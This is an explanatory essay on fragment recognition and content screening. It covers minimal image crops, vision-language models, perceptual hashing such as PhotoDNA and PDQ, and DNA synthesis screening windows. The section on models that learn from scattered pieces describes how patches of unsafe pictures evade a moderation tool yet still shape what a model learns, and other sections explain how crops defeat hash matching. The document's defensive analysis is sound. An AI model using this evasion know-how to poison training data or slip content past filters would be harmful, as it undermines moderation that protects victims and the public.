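Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, found sudden drops by another method. Using grey pictures 32 pixels square, they trained a separate network for each of 16 patch sizes, from 2 pixels a side to the full 32. Each network selected the most informative patch of its size and classified the picture from that patch alone. For 3,492 of 5,000 test pictures, confidence in the right answer fell by more than 0.5 between one size and the next smaller. The size at which this happened varied widely, even among pictures of the same kind of object. Some of the drop may reflect differences between the networks, since each size had its own.

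Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's original collection had separate classes for cars and trucks, and a small patch with a wheel in it fits both. Networks restricted to small patches often learned to recognise one of the two classes but not the other, so Fonaryov and Lindenbaum put together a collection with fewer classes that look alike. The operator of a filter can't do this when forbidden pictures resemble permitted ones, and some fragments will fit both a forbidden picture and a harmless one.

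Funke and colleagues objected to how Ullman and colleagues compared people with machines. People had selected the crops, so every crop was at the limit of what people can recognize, but nobody had looked for the equivalent limit for machines.

The results can depend on which observer selects the crops. One observer might identify birds by the beak and another by the feathers. If a crop shows just enough beak for the first observer, trimming it slightly will make that observer's recognition collapse but hardly change the second observer's, because the feathers are still there. If the second observer had selected the crops, the results would be reversed.

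Funke and colleagues therefore repeated the search with a network in place of the participants. The network, BagNet-33, can classify images as small as 33 by 33 pixels. Their program cropped a picture or lowered its resolution, kept the version for which the network gave the right answer the highest probability, and repeated this until every new version scored below 0.5. They measured the gap between the last successful version and the best of the failed ones, which is more cautious than using the worst. On Ullman and colleagues' own pictures, the average gap was still 0.99. For a picture of a pair of glasses, the probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step.

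Funke and colleagues concluded that a machine can be as sensitive to small crops as people are, and that only the precise minimal features differ. They added that, by Ullman and colleagues' reasoning, people's poor performance on machine-selected crops would show that human vision lacks something critical for recognition, which is too strong a conclusion.

The objection refutes the claim that only people have a sudden drop. It does not show that the drop is steeper for machines, because 0.99 and 0.71 measure different things. The 0.99 is a change in a single network's probability, and networks often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. The share of people who answer correctly changes by 0.71, and this change is smoother because people differ from one another.

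### Kitchen videos

The same issue affects a more recent experiment. In *Human–AI Divergence in Ego-Centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations*, Rahmaniboldaji, Rybansky and colleagues (2026) cropped 36 short kitchen videos step by step. The videos were filmed from the point of view of the person at work, and more than 4,000 participants typed what that person was doing. The researchers then gave the same crops to a video model. One step below the smallest recognizable crop, people's accuracy fell by 31 to 43 percentage points, depending on the action. The model's average confidence changed much less, from a fall of 19 points for one action to a rise of 2 for another. Funke and colleagues' argument would predict a smaller change for the model, since people had again selected the crops.

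| Experiment | Who selected the crops | Fall in people's recognition | Fall in the machine's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2016 | people | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Photographs, 2019 | a network | low | moderately high |
| Photographs, 2020 | a network | not tested | 0.99 |
| Kitchen videos, 2026 | people | 0.31 to 0.43 | −0.02 to 0.19 |

Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues also examined what was left in each crop. People tended to fail when a crop removed the object in the person's hand, while the model tended to fail when it removed the surroundings. In one video of someone putting something down, a crop left the hand and the object mostly visible but cut away 96% of the other objects in the scene. People could still identify the action, but the model wrongly predicted "close". Another crop of the same video kept most of the kitchen but only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand, and the model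 correctly predicted "put".

This last answer may not be recognition. The model had trained on about 67,000 clips from the same collection and chose from a fixed list of verbs, while the participants had to find their own words. A model that has learned which actions usually happen near which counters can often guess correctly without any view of the action.

### Vision-language models

The machines in these experiments could only choose from fixed lists. Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, can give any name they have learned, so they are natural candidates for the observer in a recognition rule. How well they recognise incomplete objects depends heavily on the test.

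Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, reduced pictures of everyday objects to broken outlines made of dots or short strokes, and kept between 12% and 100% of the fragments. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 12 categories. They were still right half of the time with 35% of the fragments. Most of the more than 1,000 vision models in the study scored barely above chance (8.3%), but GPT-4o came close to the human results without any special training. Among the other models, training set size predicted performance far better than network design did. If that pattern holds, models trained on more data will recognize fragments that most models could not identify in 2025.

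*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on partly hidden objects, asking, for example, how many tyres a truck has when something stands in front of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but all the models scored below a human baseline from three volunteers. The models judged an object's full appearance less accurately as more of it was hidden. But a model can recognise a truck and still miscount its tyres. Liu and colleagues also removed pictures in which the object was too well hidden to recognise, so their results do not show at what point recognition fails.

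In *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025), researchers fused the characters of Chinese idioms and the letters of English words, and people could still read every one. The models tested, including GPT-5, usually recognized fewer than 5% of the idioms and never more than 20% of the English words. *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) reports a similar imbalance. On 51 tests that psychologists use with patients, three leading models named objects very well but had trouble with more basic visual tasks, to a degree that would be clinically significant in a person.

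The surroundings affect these models' accuracy too. In *CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (2026), most vision-language models identified an object slightly less accurately from a crop of it than from the whole picture, though the crop helped when it was unclear which object the question was about. Specialized image-search programs did best with the crop alone, so two systems can also give different results for the same fragment.

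Many of the models in these tests are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. None of the tests repeats Ullman and colleagues' search with a vision-language model as the observer, and an operator would need such a search to know where the model's cut-off lies.

*Mirage* (Asadi, 2026) gives another reason for caution about using a model as the observer. It found that leading models readily describe images they were never given, in detail and with elaborate reasoning. One model ranked first on a standard set of questions about chest X-rays without access to any of the X-rays. If a model names the whole when given a fragment, the operator cannot assume that the name came from the fragment, because the model may have guessed it from the wording of the question. One possible check is to ask the same question with a blank picture.

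### Whose recognition counts

A recognition rule has no single cut-off, because people and models recognise different things. A model that identifies things by their surroundings may recognise a crop that means nothing to a human reviewer, but fail to understand fused words that any reader understands. If a service's human reviewers set the standard and a model enforces it, the model will flag some inputs the reviewers would not recognise and miss some that they would.

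The choice of observer should depend on the harm. If the danger is that people will identify the victim in a compromising picture, the observers should be people, especially those who know the victim. They may need much less of the picture than a stranger does, because familiarity makes a fragment easier to recognise. For the same reason, Ullman and colleagues could use each participant only once per picture. If the danger is that a model will learn something from the picture, a reviewer's failure to recognise it is little reassurance.

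An operator who worries about recognition by both people and models could forbid a crop when either recognizes it. This reduces false negatives but can increase false positives. Suppose a reviewer and a model each wrongly identify 1% of permitted crops as parts of forbidden pictures. The combined rule would block 2% of permitted crops if they never made the same mistake, and 1% if they always did. The experiments suggest that people and models make rather different mistakes, so the figure would probably be nearer to 2%.

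Even then, the rule judges one crop at a time.

### Models that learn from scattered pieces

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, tested what happens when a vision-language model trains on pieces of a picture but never on the whole. Their main experiments used harmless pictures, 20 each of food, animals and landmarks. They gave each picture a made-up code, such as "ar957", and cut it into 4, 16 or 64 patches. They then trained open models further on the patches, each paired with its picture's code.

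They then tested the models in two ways. In one test, they showed a model a whole picture and measured the probability it assigned to each of the 20 codes. In the other, they gave it only a name, such as "cat" or "Eiffel Tower". The second test is harder because the model has to connect the code with the idea of a cat after being given the code only with scraps of fur and background. Zhou and colleagues call the ability behind both results visual stitching.

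They scored the answers by rank. For picture *i*, let *r*ᵢ be the number of wrong codes that the model considers more probable than the right one. A rank of 0 means that the right code came first, and 19 means that it came last. The mean rank over the 20 pictures is

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₂₀) / 20.

A model that ranked the codes at random would average (0 + 1 + … + 19) / 20 = 9.5.

With whole pictures, all the models did well. Most mean ranks were close to zero for pictures cut into 4 or 16 patches, and the worst, for food pictures cut into 64, was below 3. Landmarks were easiest because a small part of a famous building is often distinctive.

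With names alone, the results were weaker and varied more between models. Several models had trouble even after training on uncut pictures, so part of the difficulty was in linking a picture to its name. Models trained on quarters did better than models trained on whole pictures. Zhou and colleagues suggest that cutting a picture up gives a model several views of it, which helps it generalize. At 64 patches, most models fell to nearly random ranks on food and animals, and only the Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families still did clearly better. Telling the models where each patch belonged in the picture made the results worse.

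These results could have a simpler explanation. One of the 16 patches of a dog picture may show the dog's whole face, and a model could learn the code from that patch alone. If so, an operator could solve the problem by removing that patch, and a rule for single fragments would be enough.

Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways. They first took ambiguous patches and tested, at different points in training, whether the models could name what the full picture showed. The right name ranked low at first and rose as training went on, although the training had paired patches only with codes, never with names. The most likely reason is that the models linked each ambiguous patch to clearer ones with the same code.

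For the second test, they removed every patch from which a model already ranked the right name among its top few guesses, and trained only on the rest. The right name then ranked lower, but still well above chance.

An "ambiguous" patch here can still carry information. A patch of brown fur that leaves "dog" in seventh place out of 20 makes "frog" less likely. So the test shows that weak clues can add up, and they can do so quickly. Suppose that each of 16 patches favours a dog over a cat by only 1.3 to 1, and that the two animals are equally likely at first. A single patch then raises the probability of a dog from 50% to 57%. If the patches are independent, combining all 16 gives odds of 1.3¹⁶, or about 67 to 1, which makes a dog more than 98% likely. Real patches of one photograph overlap in what they reveal, so the true figure would be lower, but the clues would still add up.

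Language models can do something similar with text. Zhou and colleagues compare their result with an experiment by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, who trained a language model only on distances between known cities and a city that the training data never named. The trained model could then name the city as Paris. A single distance can't identify the city because it fits every place on a circle around the known one. Two distances usually leave two places, where the circles cross, and a third determines which is correct.

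Models can also draw a conclusion by combining a new fact with their existing knowledge. After training on the sentence "John Doe is from Tokyo", for example, a model may answer that John Doe speaks Japanese, because its existing knowledge already linked Tokyo to Japanese. Under a recovery rule, a model's existing knowledge therefore counts among its fragments.

Zhou and colleagues also tested unsafe pictures. A moderation tool flagged all of the whole pictures but missed most of the small patches cut from them. Training a model on the missed patches still influenced how it later described the whole pictures.

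The ability was unreliable in 2025. Results fluctuated during training and appeared only at certain learning rates, which control how much each example changes the model. A good mean rank also doesn't mean the model will give the right code when asked, because any rank above 0 means that some wrong code was more probable. Zhou and colleagues tested only open models and describe their work on unsafe pictures as a proof of concept. Models with around 10 billion parameters generally did best, and the researchers suspect that larger ones memorized the individual patches instead.

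The experiments also gave the models a considerable advantage, since every patch of a picture carried the same unique code, which the models could use to link the patches. A moderator could likewise group the training data by code and check all 64 patches of a picture together. Ordinary captions are less helpful, because thousands of unrelated pictures may share one.

Someone may be able to recover a dog from a full set of patches even when they could not recover it from any single patch. A reviewer can therefore be right that a square of brown fur does not show a dog, and right about every other patch, without establishing whether the set reveals one. The same problem arises when a reviewer judges the requests in a decomposition attack one at a time.

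## Matching known illegal images after cropping

Services that look for images of child sexual abuse can avoid choosing an observer. They keep a list of pictures that people have already judged illegal and check whether each new upload closely resembles one of them. Under this resemblance rule, the restricted category consists of the listed pictures and everything within a set distance of them.

The service stores a hash of each known picture, a short code computed from the file, so it does not have to store the picture itself. Older hashes such as MD5 find only exact copies, because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different code. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, explains that pictures often gain a watermark or change format as people share them. The old code then fails to match, and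 an investigator has to look at the same abuse again. This happens at least hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement.

A perceptual hash is a code computed from how a picture looks, so similar pictures get similar codes. Companies can exchange these codes without exchanging the pictures. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) describes how the company hashes terrorist propaganda that it removes and shares the codes with smaller firms through GIFCT, an industry group that works against terrorism online.

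### From a picture to a code

One of the simplest methods shrinks a picture to 8 by 8 grey pixels. It then writes a 1 for each pixel brighter than the average and a 0 for each of the rest, which gives a 64-bit code (McKeown, 2025, *Beyond Hamming Distance*).

A 4-by-4 version is small enough to work through by hand. The second column of the table gives the brightness of each pixel in a listed picture, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The average brightness is 50.

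| Row | Brightness of the listed picture | Its code | Code of a copy with a logo | Code of a cropped copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 80, 20, 30 | 1100 | 1100 | 1000 |
| 2 | 85, 70, 25, 20 | 1100 | 1100 | 1000 |
| 3 | 30, 20, 80, 75 | 0011 | 0011 | 0111 |
| 4 | 10, 15, 90, 60 | 0011 | 1011 | 0111 |
| Bits that differ from the listed code | | | 1 | 4 |

The Hamming distance between two codes *a* and *b* is the number of positions at which they differ:

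*d*(*a*, *b*) = the number of *i* for which *a*ᵢ ≠ *b*ᵢ.

The operator picks a threshold *t*, here 2, and two pictures match if *d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ *t*. Someone adds a bright logo to the bottom left corner of a copy, raising that pixel from 10 to 74 and the average to 54. Only one bit changes, so the copy still matches.

If someone instead cuts off the left quarter of the original, the program stretches the remaining three columns over four before computing the code. The top row's 80, 20 and 30 become 80, 40, 23 and 30, and only the first of these is above the new average of about 49. One bit changes in every row, and the distance of 4 is too large for a match. The crop left the remaining pixels unchanged but moved the line between light and dark.

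A threshold of 4 would catch the cropped copy, but it would also match more unrelated pictures. Two unrelated pictures agree on each bit about half of the time by chance, so if the bits are independent, 3.8% of unrelated pictures fall within a distance of 4, compared with 0.2% within a distance of 2.

### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, the most widely used of these systems, in 2009. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a study by Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, reports that PhotoDNA's users include all of Microsoft's services, hundreds of other technology companies, and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse images in the United States.

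Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA method. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from the few details its creators disclosed and from other people's reconstructions. The program shrinks a picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square it records four numbers, which measure how sharply the brightness changes in each of four directions. The result is a code of 144 numbers from 0 to 255. Users usually compare two codes by straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, so PhotoDNA's thresholds are not counts of differing bits.

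PDQ, which Facebook released as open source in 2019, gives each picture a 256-bit code. Its developers recommend counting two pictures as a match when their codes differ in no more than about 30 bits. The codes of unrelated pictures differ in about 128 bits on average.

NeuralHash, which Apple introduced in 2021, uses a neural network to produce a 96-bit code. Apple planned to check photographs on users' own devices during upload to iCloud, but withdrew the plan after privacy and security experts criticized it. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that NeuralHash is still on every Apple device, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed.

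### How far a crop moves the code

McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, tested six programs on a collection of a million photographs from Flickr. The six were PDQ, NeuralHash, Blockhash, pHash, Wavehash and ColourHash. Microsoft controls access to PhotoDNA, so they left it out. They altered 250,000 of the photographs in seven ways:

- adding a black border
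- compressing the file heavily
- cropping 5% from each side, which leaves 81% of the area
- mirroring the picture
- enlarging it by half
- shrinking it to a Windows thumbnail
- adding a watermark

They then measured the share of bits that differed between each altered copy and its original. Unrelated photographs differ in about half of their bits.

| Program | Compressed copy | Enlarged copy | Cropped copy |
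|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0.8% | 0.4% | 6.1% |
| Wavehash | 0.3% | 0.1% | 10.5% |
| Blockhash | 1.0% | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| pHash | 0.5% | 0.2% | 16.9% |
| PDQ | 0.9% | 2.4% | 32.6% |

Compression changed about 2 of the 256 bits in a PDQ hash, while cropping changed about 83, far more than the recommended threshold of 30 for a match. Dalins and colleagues found the same with 225,887 real images from police investigations. PDQ matched 99.96% of the images after a change of format, but even small crops put images past the threshold. PDQ's documentation also describes this weakness.

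A low figure in the table is not enough to make a program useful, because a program that gave every picture the same code would be unaffected by cropping. Wavehash handled cropping better than most, but it also gave 5,527 of the million photographs the same code. ColourHash is missing from the table because three of its codes together covered more than 60,000 photographs.

The table reflects how these programs use position. Measure positions across a picture from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. After McKeown and Buchanan's crop, a detail at *x* moves to

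*x*′ = (*x* − 0.05) / 0.9.

The centre of the picture stays in place, but a detail 0.10 of the way across moves to about 0.056. Blockhash compares average brightness on a grid 16 cells wide, so this detail moves 0.7 of a cell. Cropping shifts most of the picture slightly against the grid, while adding a logo changes only the cells it covers.

Each bit in a PDQ or pHash code records how strongly a certain pattern of light and dark waves is present across the whole picture. McKeown covered one corner of 20,000 photographs with the same small image and checked which bits stopped being useful for telling the photographs apart. With the simple brightness method they were the bits for that corner, but with pHash and PDQ they were spread across the code in a grid. The finest waves in PDQ have about eight cycles across the picture, so a shift of 5% of the width moves them 0.4 of a cycle, close to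 the half cycle that would turn light bands into dark ones. pHash keeps only waves of up to about four cycles, which the same shift moves by up to 0.2 of a cycle. This is probably why cropping changed twice as large a share of PDQ's bits as of pHash's.

Mirroring disturbed most of the programs even more than cropping did, but an operator can easily deal with it by storing a second code for the mirrored picture. Steinebach also notes that Microsoft announced an update to PhotoDNA for mirroring and rotation in 2023. Storing a code for every possible crop, however, is impractical because the cut can fall anywhere.

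The operator can raise the threshold instead. Steinebach tried this with PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses. At a threshold of 150, the program recognised nearly 99% of heavily compressed copies and never matched two different photographs, but it missed most copies with a narrow strip cropped along two edges. A threshold of 225 caught 96% of those cropped copies, but 0.3% of the photographs then matched a different photograph, and the program still missed copies with somewhat larger crops. He concluded that a threshold between 150 and 175 was a good compromise, and that a service checking billions of pictures might need a lower one.

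Some false matches are between related pictures. In a larger collection, Steinebach found that photographs taken moments apart, such as shots of the same giraffes with their heads in different positions, could get similar codes. If one frame from a series is on the list, the rule may therefore also cover the frames taken just before or after it, whether or not they would be illegal on their own.

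### Hashing each object separately

Another remedy is to give each part of the picture its own code, which can still match if a crop leaves that part intact. Steinebach, Liu and Yannikos worked on this idea in *Efficient cropping-resistant robust image hashing* (2014), using a program that divides a picture into regions by brightness.

Steinebach, Berwanger and Liu (2023), in *Image Hashing Robust Against Cropping and Rotation*, used a neural network to find the objects in a picture, such as people and cars. Their program turned each object to a standard orientation and computed a 256-bit code for it. Most pictures yielded one to six objects, and the program stored up to 37 per picture. One version painted everything around the object white before computing the code, and another kept the background.

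The test used 1,000 altered pictures and another 1,000 to measure false positives. The version with white backgrounds recognised 93.3% of pictures after scaling and at least 76% after rotation, but its false positive rate was 19.6% for rotated pictures, compared with 0.1% for the other alterations. Outlines on plain white resemble one another, especially once the program has turned them the same way. When the background was kept, the false positive rate for rotated pictures fell to 0.1%, and the program still recognised 81% to 95% of them.

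Steinebach and colleagues give no separate figure for cropping, so the main reason to expect their method to handle crops is its design. A crop that cuts through every object leaves no intact object to match. The network also has to find the same objects in the crop as in the original, and it may fail to when the surroundings are gone. Because the method is more fragile than an ordinary hash under simple changes such as scaling, Steinebach and colleagues recommend storing a code for the whole picture as well.

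The codes take up little space. Steinebach and colleagues estimate 580 megabytes for a million pictures, where an older method based on hundreds of distinctive points in each picture would need 250 gigabytes. False matches are a more serious cost. If a listed picture and an upload each have *m* regions, the program may have to make *m*² comparisons between them. Let *p* be the chance that two unrelated regions match. The expected number of false matches for the pair of pictures is then

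*m* × *m* × *p* = *m*²*p*.

Suppose a service has a million pictures on its list, receives a million innocent uploads a day, and uses codes with a *p* of one in a trillion. With one code per picture, it makes 10⁶ × 10⁶ = 10¹² comparisons a day, which produce one false match on average. With six regions per picture, the average rises to 36 a day, and with 37 regions it rises to 1,369.

The calculation assumes that *p* is the same for a region as for a whole picture. *p* is probably higher for a region, because a region contains less detail. The service could lower the threshold until *p* had fallen by a factor of *m*², but it would then miss some of the altered copies that dividing the pictures was meant to catch.

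### One in 50 billion

A 2023 European Commission report put PhotoDNA's false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the estimate to a 2019 report by Farid, which does not explain how he arrived at it. Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid had written down the same number in 2008 as a goal for the technology.

In their own test, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces with one another, which made about 20.5 billion pairs. They also identified at least 4,629 pictures that should match another in the set because they were duplicates, had a different colour filter, or showed nearly the same pose.

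| System and threshold | Pairs of different pictures that matched | Similar pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes only | 12 | 64.7% |
| PhotoDNA, 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| PhotoDNA, 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The misses are partly due to the test counting two photographs in nearly the same pose as similar, even though they are not copies. NeuralHash would also have missed fewer if the test had allowed codes to differ slightly, as Apple's design apparently did, but it would have produced more false matches. Heavily blurring the faces raised its false matches from 12 to 270.

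Neither system produced any false matches in a set of the same size without people. Portraits share a layout, with a face in the middle and a plain background, which probably makes their codes more alike. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel chose faces because abuse images often contain them, but they had no access to real abuse images and acknowledge that rates for those may be lower.

Whether the test refutes the estimate depends on what the estimate measures. Suppose first that it means one false match in 50 billion comparisons. The test should then have produced 0.41 false matches on average (20.5 / 50), and at least one about a third of the time. The single match at a threshold of 150 is therefore compatible with the estimate, but the 32 matches at 175 are not. Microsoft has not disclosed which threshold it uses.

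The 2008 goal, however, concerned how often the technology would "misclassify an image", and a service compares each image with an entire list. With a list of a million faces and the rate from the test at 150, the chance that an innocent portrait matches something is

10⁶ / (20.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1 in 20,500.

At 175 it is about 1 in 640. Both rates are far higher than 1 in 50 billion, though the first is based on a single matching pair.

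Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel themselves project even higher rates, estimating that in a set of 100 million faces, 0.51% would falsely match another face at a threshold of 150, and 16.1% at 175. Those figures are for comparing all the faces with one another. A service compares uploads only with its list of known images, so its false-match rate depends on the length of the list and does not rise just because more people upload pictures.

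Apple reproduced all of the results and told the researchers that it was looking for solutions. Microsoft began discussions with them. Apple's original plan had a further protection, which was to judge whole accounts rather than single images and flag an account only after about 30 matches. If false matches were independent, an account with one expected false match would practically never reach 30. But one person's photographs tend to show the same faces in the same rooms, so a user with one false match is more likely than average to have others. The threshold would also have let a user with a handful of listed pictures go unnoticed.

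Figures from actual use are more reassuring. Microsoft reports that in 2024 it scanned over 9.6 billion images and videos in its communication services with PhotoDNA and MD5, identified over 26,000 as abuse material, and reversed its decision on 22 of those (less than 0.1%). Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite a similar rate of 0.12% from Meta. But Microsoft's staff also review matches, and its figures do not show how many false matches they discarded before a decision was made.

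Defenders of scanning consider such review the right answer to false matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response*, written before the new study, compares detection with speed cameras and airport scanners, which also make mistakes. Society keeps these tools and adds procedures so that the mistakes do not harm innocent people. This is a good argument against demanding zero errors, but a reviewer who clears an innocent user must look at that person's private picture to do so. The dispute continues in the European Union, where lawmakers are negotiating rules on scanning private messages. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026) reported on 1 December that 594 researchers had signed a letter calling the available detection technologies unreliable, including those meant to detect the grooming of children.

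### Outside the list

Even a perfect perceptual hash could not find a picture that nobody has listed, so it would miss all newly made abuse images, which may show a child who is still in danger. The same limit applies to *Image Intercept*, a matching tool that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, offers to small businesses. Searching for new material requires a classifier, which has its own decision boundary. Internet Policy Review's *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* argues that European law should treat this search separately and require a credible plan for testing it before anyone deploys it.

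The category also changes whenever somebody edits the list. Steinebach points out that PhotoDNA works on any kind of picture, so anyone who replaces the list of abuse images with another list can use the same system to search for something else. A mistake on the list affects every service that uses it, so Microsoft uses trained analysts to check the images behind the codes it receives from charities and other companies.

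A correct match can still lead to the wrong person. Internet Policy Review reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations after automated detection had flagged abuse material on social media. Criminals had hijacked the accounts, and the owners had done nothing wrong.

Suppose that a listed photograph shows a victim in a room with a mass-produced poster on the wall. A crop to the victim's face could cause serious harm, because people who know the victim would recognise it, but a hash of the whole photograph will probably not match the crop. If the service hashes regions separately, a crop to the poster may match, and so may an innocent photograph of the same poster in another home. DNA screening can set a minimum sequence length, but a minimum crop size would not separate the face from the poster. A match is evidence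 of where a fragment came from, but somebody has to look at what the fragment shows to decide whether it is itself unlawful or harmful.

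## Screening DNA orders by length of sequence

DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Laboratories can order a particular sequence online. Short pieces arrive within 24 hours in many parts of the world, and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). The consortium held workshops on screening with the industry for the US government.

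A customer could order part of a dangerous virus, so many companies compare orders with known hazards before making the DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

Unlike a cropped picture, a piece of DNA has a length that can be counted in letters, so US policy sets the minimum length at which a company must check a piece.

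### What counts as a sequence of concern

The industry calls a stretch of DNA that screening should catch a "sequence of concern". When a company finds one in an order, it has to check that the customer works for a legitimate institution and has a legitimate need. It doesn't refuse the order automatically, because laboratories that develop vaccines or diagnostic tests order such sequences too. Whether an order is restricted therefore depends on the buyer as well as the sequence. A DNA company has the customer's name and delivery address and has time to ask questions, which most chatbots do not.

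The earliest US definition came in 2010, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended that companies look for sequences unique to "regulated agents", the pathogens and toxins on two federal control lists. EBRC calls this kind of definition concise but says it doesn't fully reflect hazard. Many sequences unique to a listed organism are harmless, since a dangerous bacterium also needs genes for routine cell functions, and some hazardous sequences come from organisms on neither list.

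HHS widened the definition in 2023. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office responsible for emergency preparedness, the definition now includes every sequence that contributes to toxicity or the ability to cause disease, whether or not the source is regulated. HHS asked companies to adopt this definition "as soon as it is practical to do so".

The change replaced a rule based on what a sequence resembles with one based on what it contributes to. A company can apply the old rule by finding the sequence's closest known relative and checking whether that relative is on a list. To apply the new rule, the company has to know what the sequence does, which may depend on the cell that contains it. In its *NASS response to EO 14292* (2025), EBRC asked the government to move beyond lists of organisms within 18 months. *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian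 and colleagues, 2026) also argues for screening by function, but lists a standard definition of "functions of concern" among the problems still to solve.

### From 200 letters to 50

A screening program usually checks an order one window at a time, where a window is a run of consecutive letters of fixed length. With a 200-letter window, it checks letters 1 to 200, then 2 to 201, and so on to the end. An order of *n* letters contains *n* − *L* + 1 windows of length *L*, so an order shorter than the window contains none.

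HHS recommended a screening window of 200 letters in 2010 and 50 in 2023. In 2023 it also extended its advice, which had covered only double-stranded DNA, to RNA and single-stranded DNA, because laboratories can now convert one type into another (Federal Register, 2023).

A shorter window makes splitting a sequence more work. Keeping every piece of a 3,000-letter sequence below the window takes at least 16 pieces with a 200-letter window and 62 with a 50-letter window. But joining pieces has also become easier. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this as the reason for a further recommendation that companies check whether pieces shorter than 50 letters in an order would fit together into a longer sequence of concern.

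This last check is a recovery rule. To find pieces that fit together, a program has to examine them as a set, whereas it can match a 50-letter window without examining the rest of the order. The US framework of 2024 also included a plan for companies to compare all the pieces that one customer ordered, in bulk or over time. The screening program would then be a stateful monitor, because it would need a record of the customer's earlier orders.

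### The rules in December 2026

| US document | Shortest stretch that companies check | What counts as a sequence of concern | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2010 | 200 letters | sequences unique to regulated agents | nobody (voluntary) |
| HHS guidance, 2023 | 50 letters, plus shorter pieces that fit together | anything that contributes to disease or toxicity | nobody (voluntary) |
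| Framework, 2024 | 200 letters, with a change to 50 planned for October 2026 | closest matches to regulated agents, with more planned for October 2026 | sellers to federally funded buyers |
| National policy, 2026 | 50 letters | sequences identified by a federal list and algorithm | sellers to federally funded buyers |

The 2024 framework turned voluntary advice into a condition of funding. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, anyone who received federal money for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that followed the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* gives 13 October 2026 as the date for the shorter screening window, the check on pieces from one customer, and efforts to cover hazards from unregulated organisms.

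In May 2025, however, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The White House issued the new policy, NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after that deadline and after the date set for the planned changes.

*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists the policy's main requirements. Federally funded buyers must use certified suppliers. Those suppliers must run every order of 50 or more letters through a program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also maintains the list and algorithm for identifying sequences of concern. Suppliers must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, up from three. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a laboratory, must refuse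 any job that a verified program has not authorized. The policy takes effect in stages and reaches full force in October 2027.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but criticized its 50-letter minimum, because someone could order many shorter pieces from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, so the many already in laboratories remain open to misuse. Both objections appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

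The policy does not cover private buyers. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would address this gap, but neither has become law. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law that covers every supplier, and to pass it early in the session that begins in January 2027. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes one of the Senate proposals, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. The act would require all companies that sell to US customers to screen orders, and would subject them to audits and adversarial tests.

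No other government had put a mandate into effect by June 2026, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). The European Union had included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, New Zealand had introduced legislation, and the United Kingdom had named mandatory screening as a priority. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that US rules may have some effect abroad in the meantime because foreign companies want access to the US market. IFP reports that a German company improved its screening so that its customers could qualify for US research grants. NIST has tested companies' screening monthly since August 2025. IFP also reports that several studies have found screening across the industry inadequate.

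### Chance matches

If a 50-letter window catches more than a 200-letter one, a 10-letter window would catch even more, but it would also flag practically every order because short runs of letters recur by chance.

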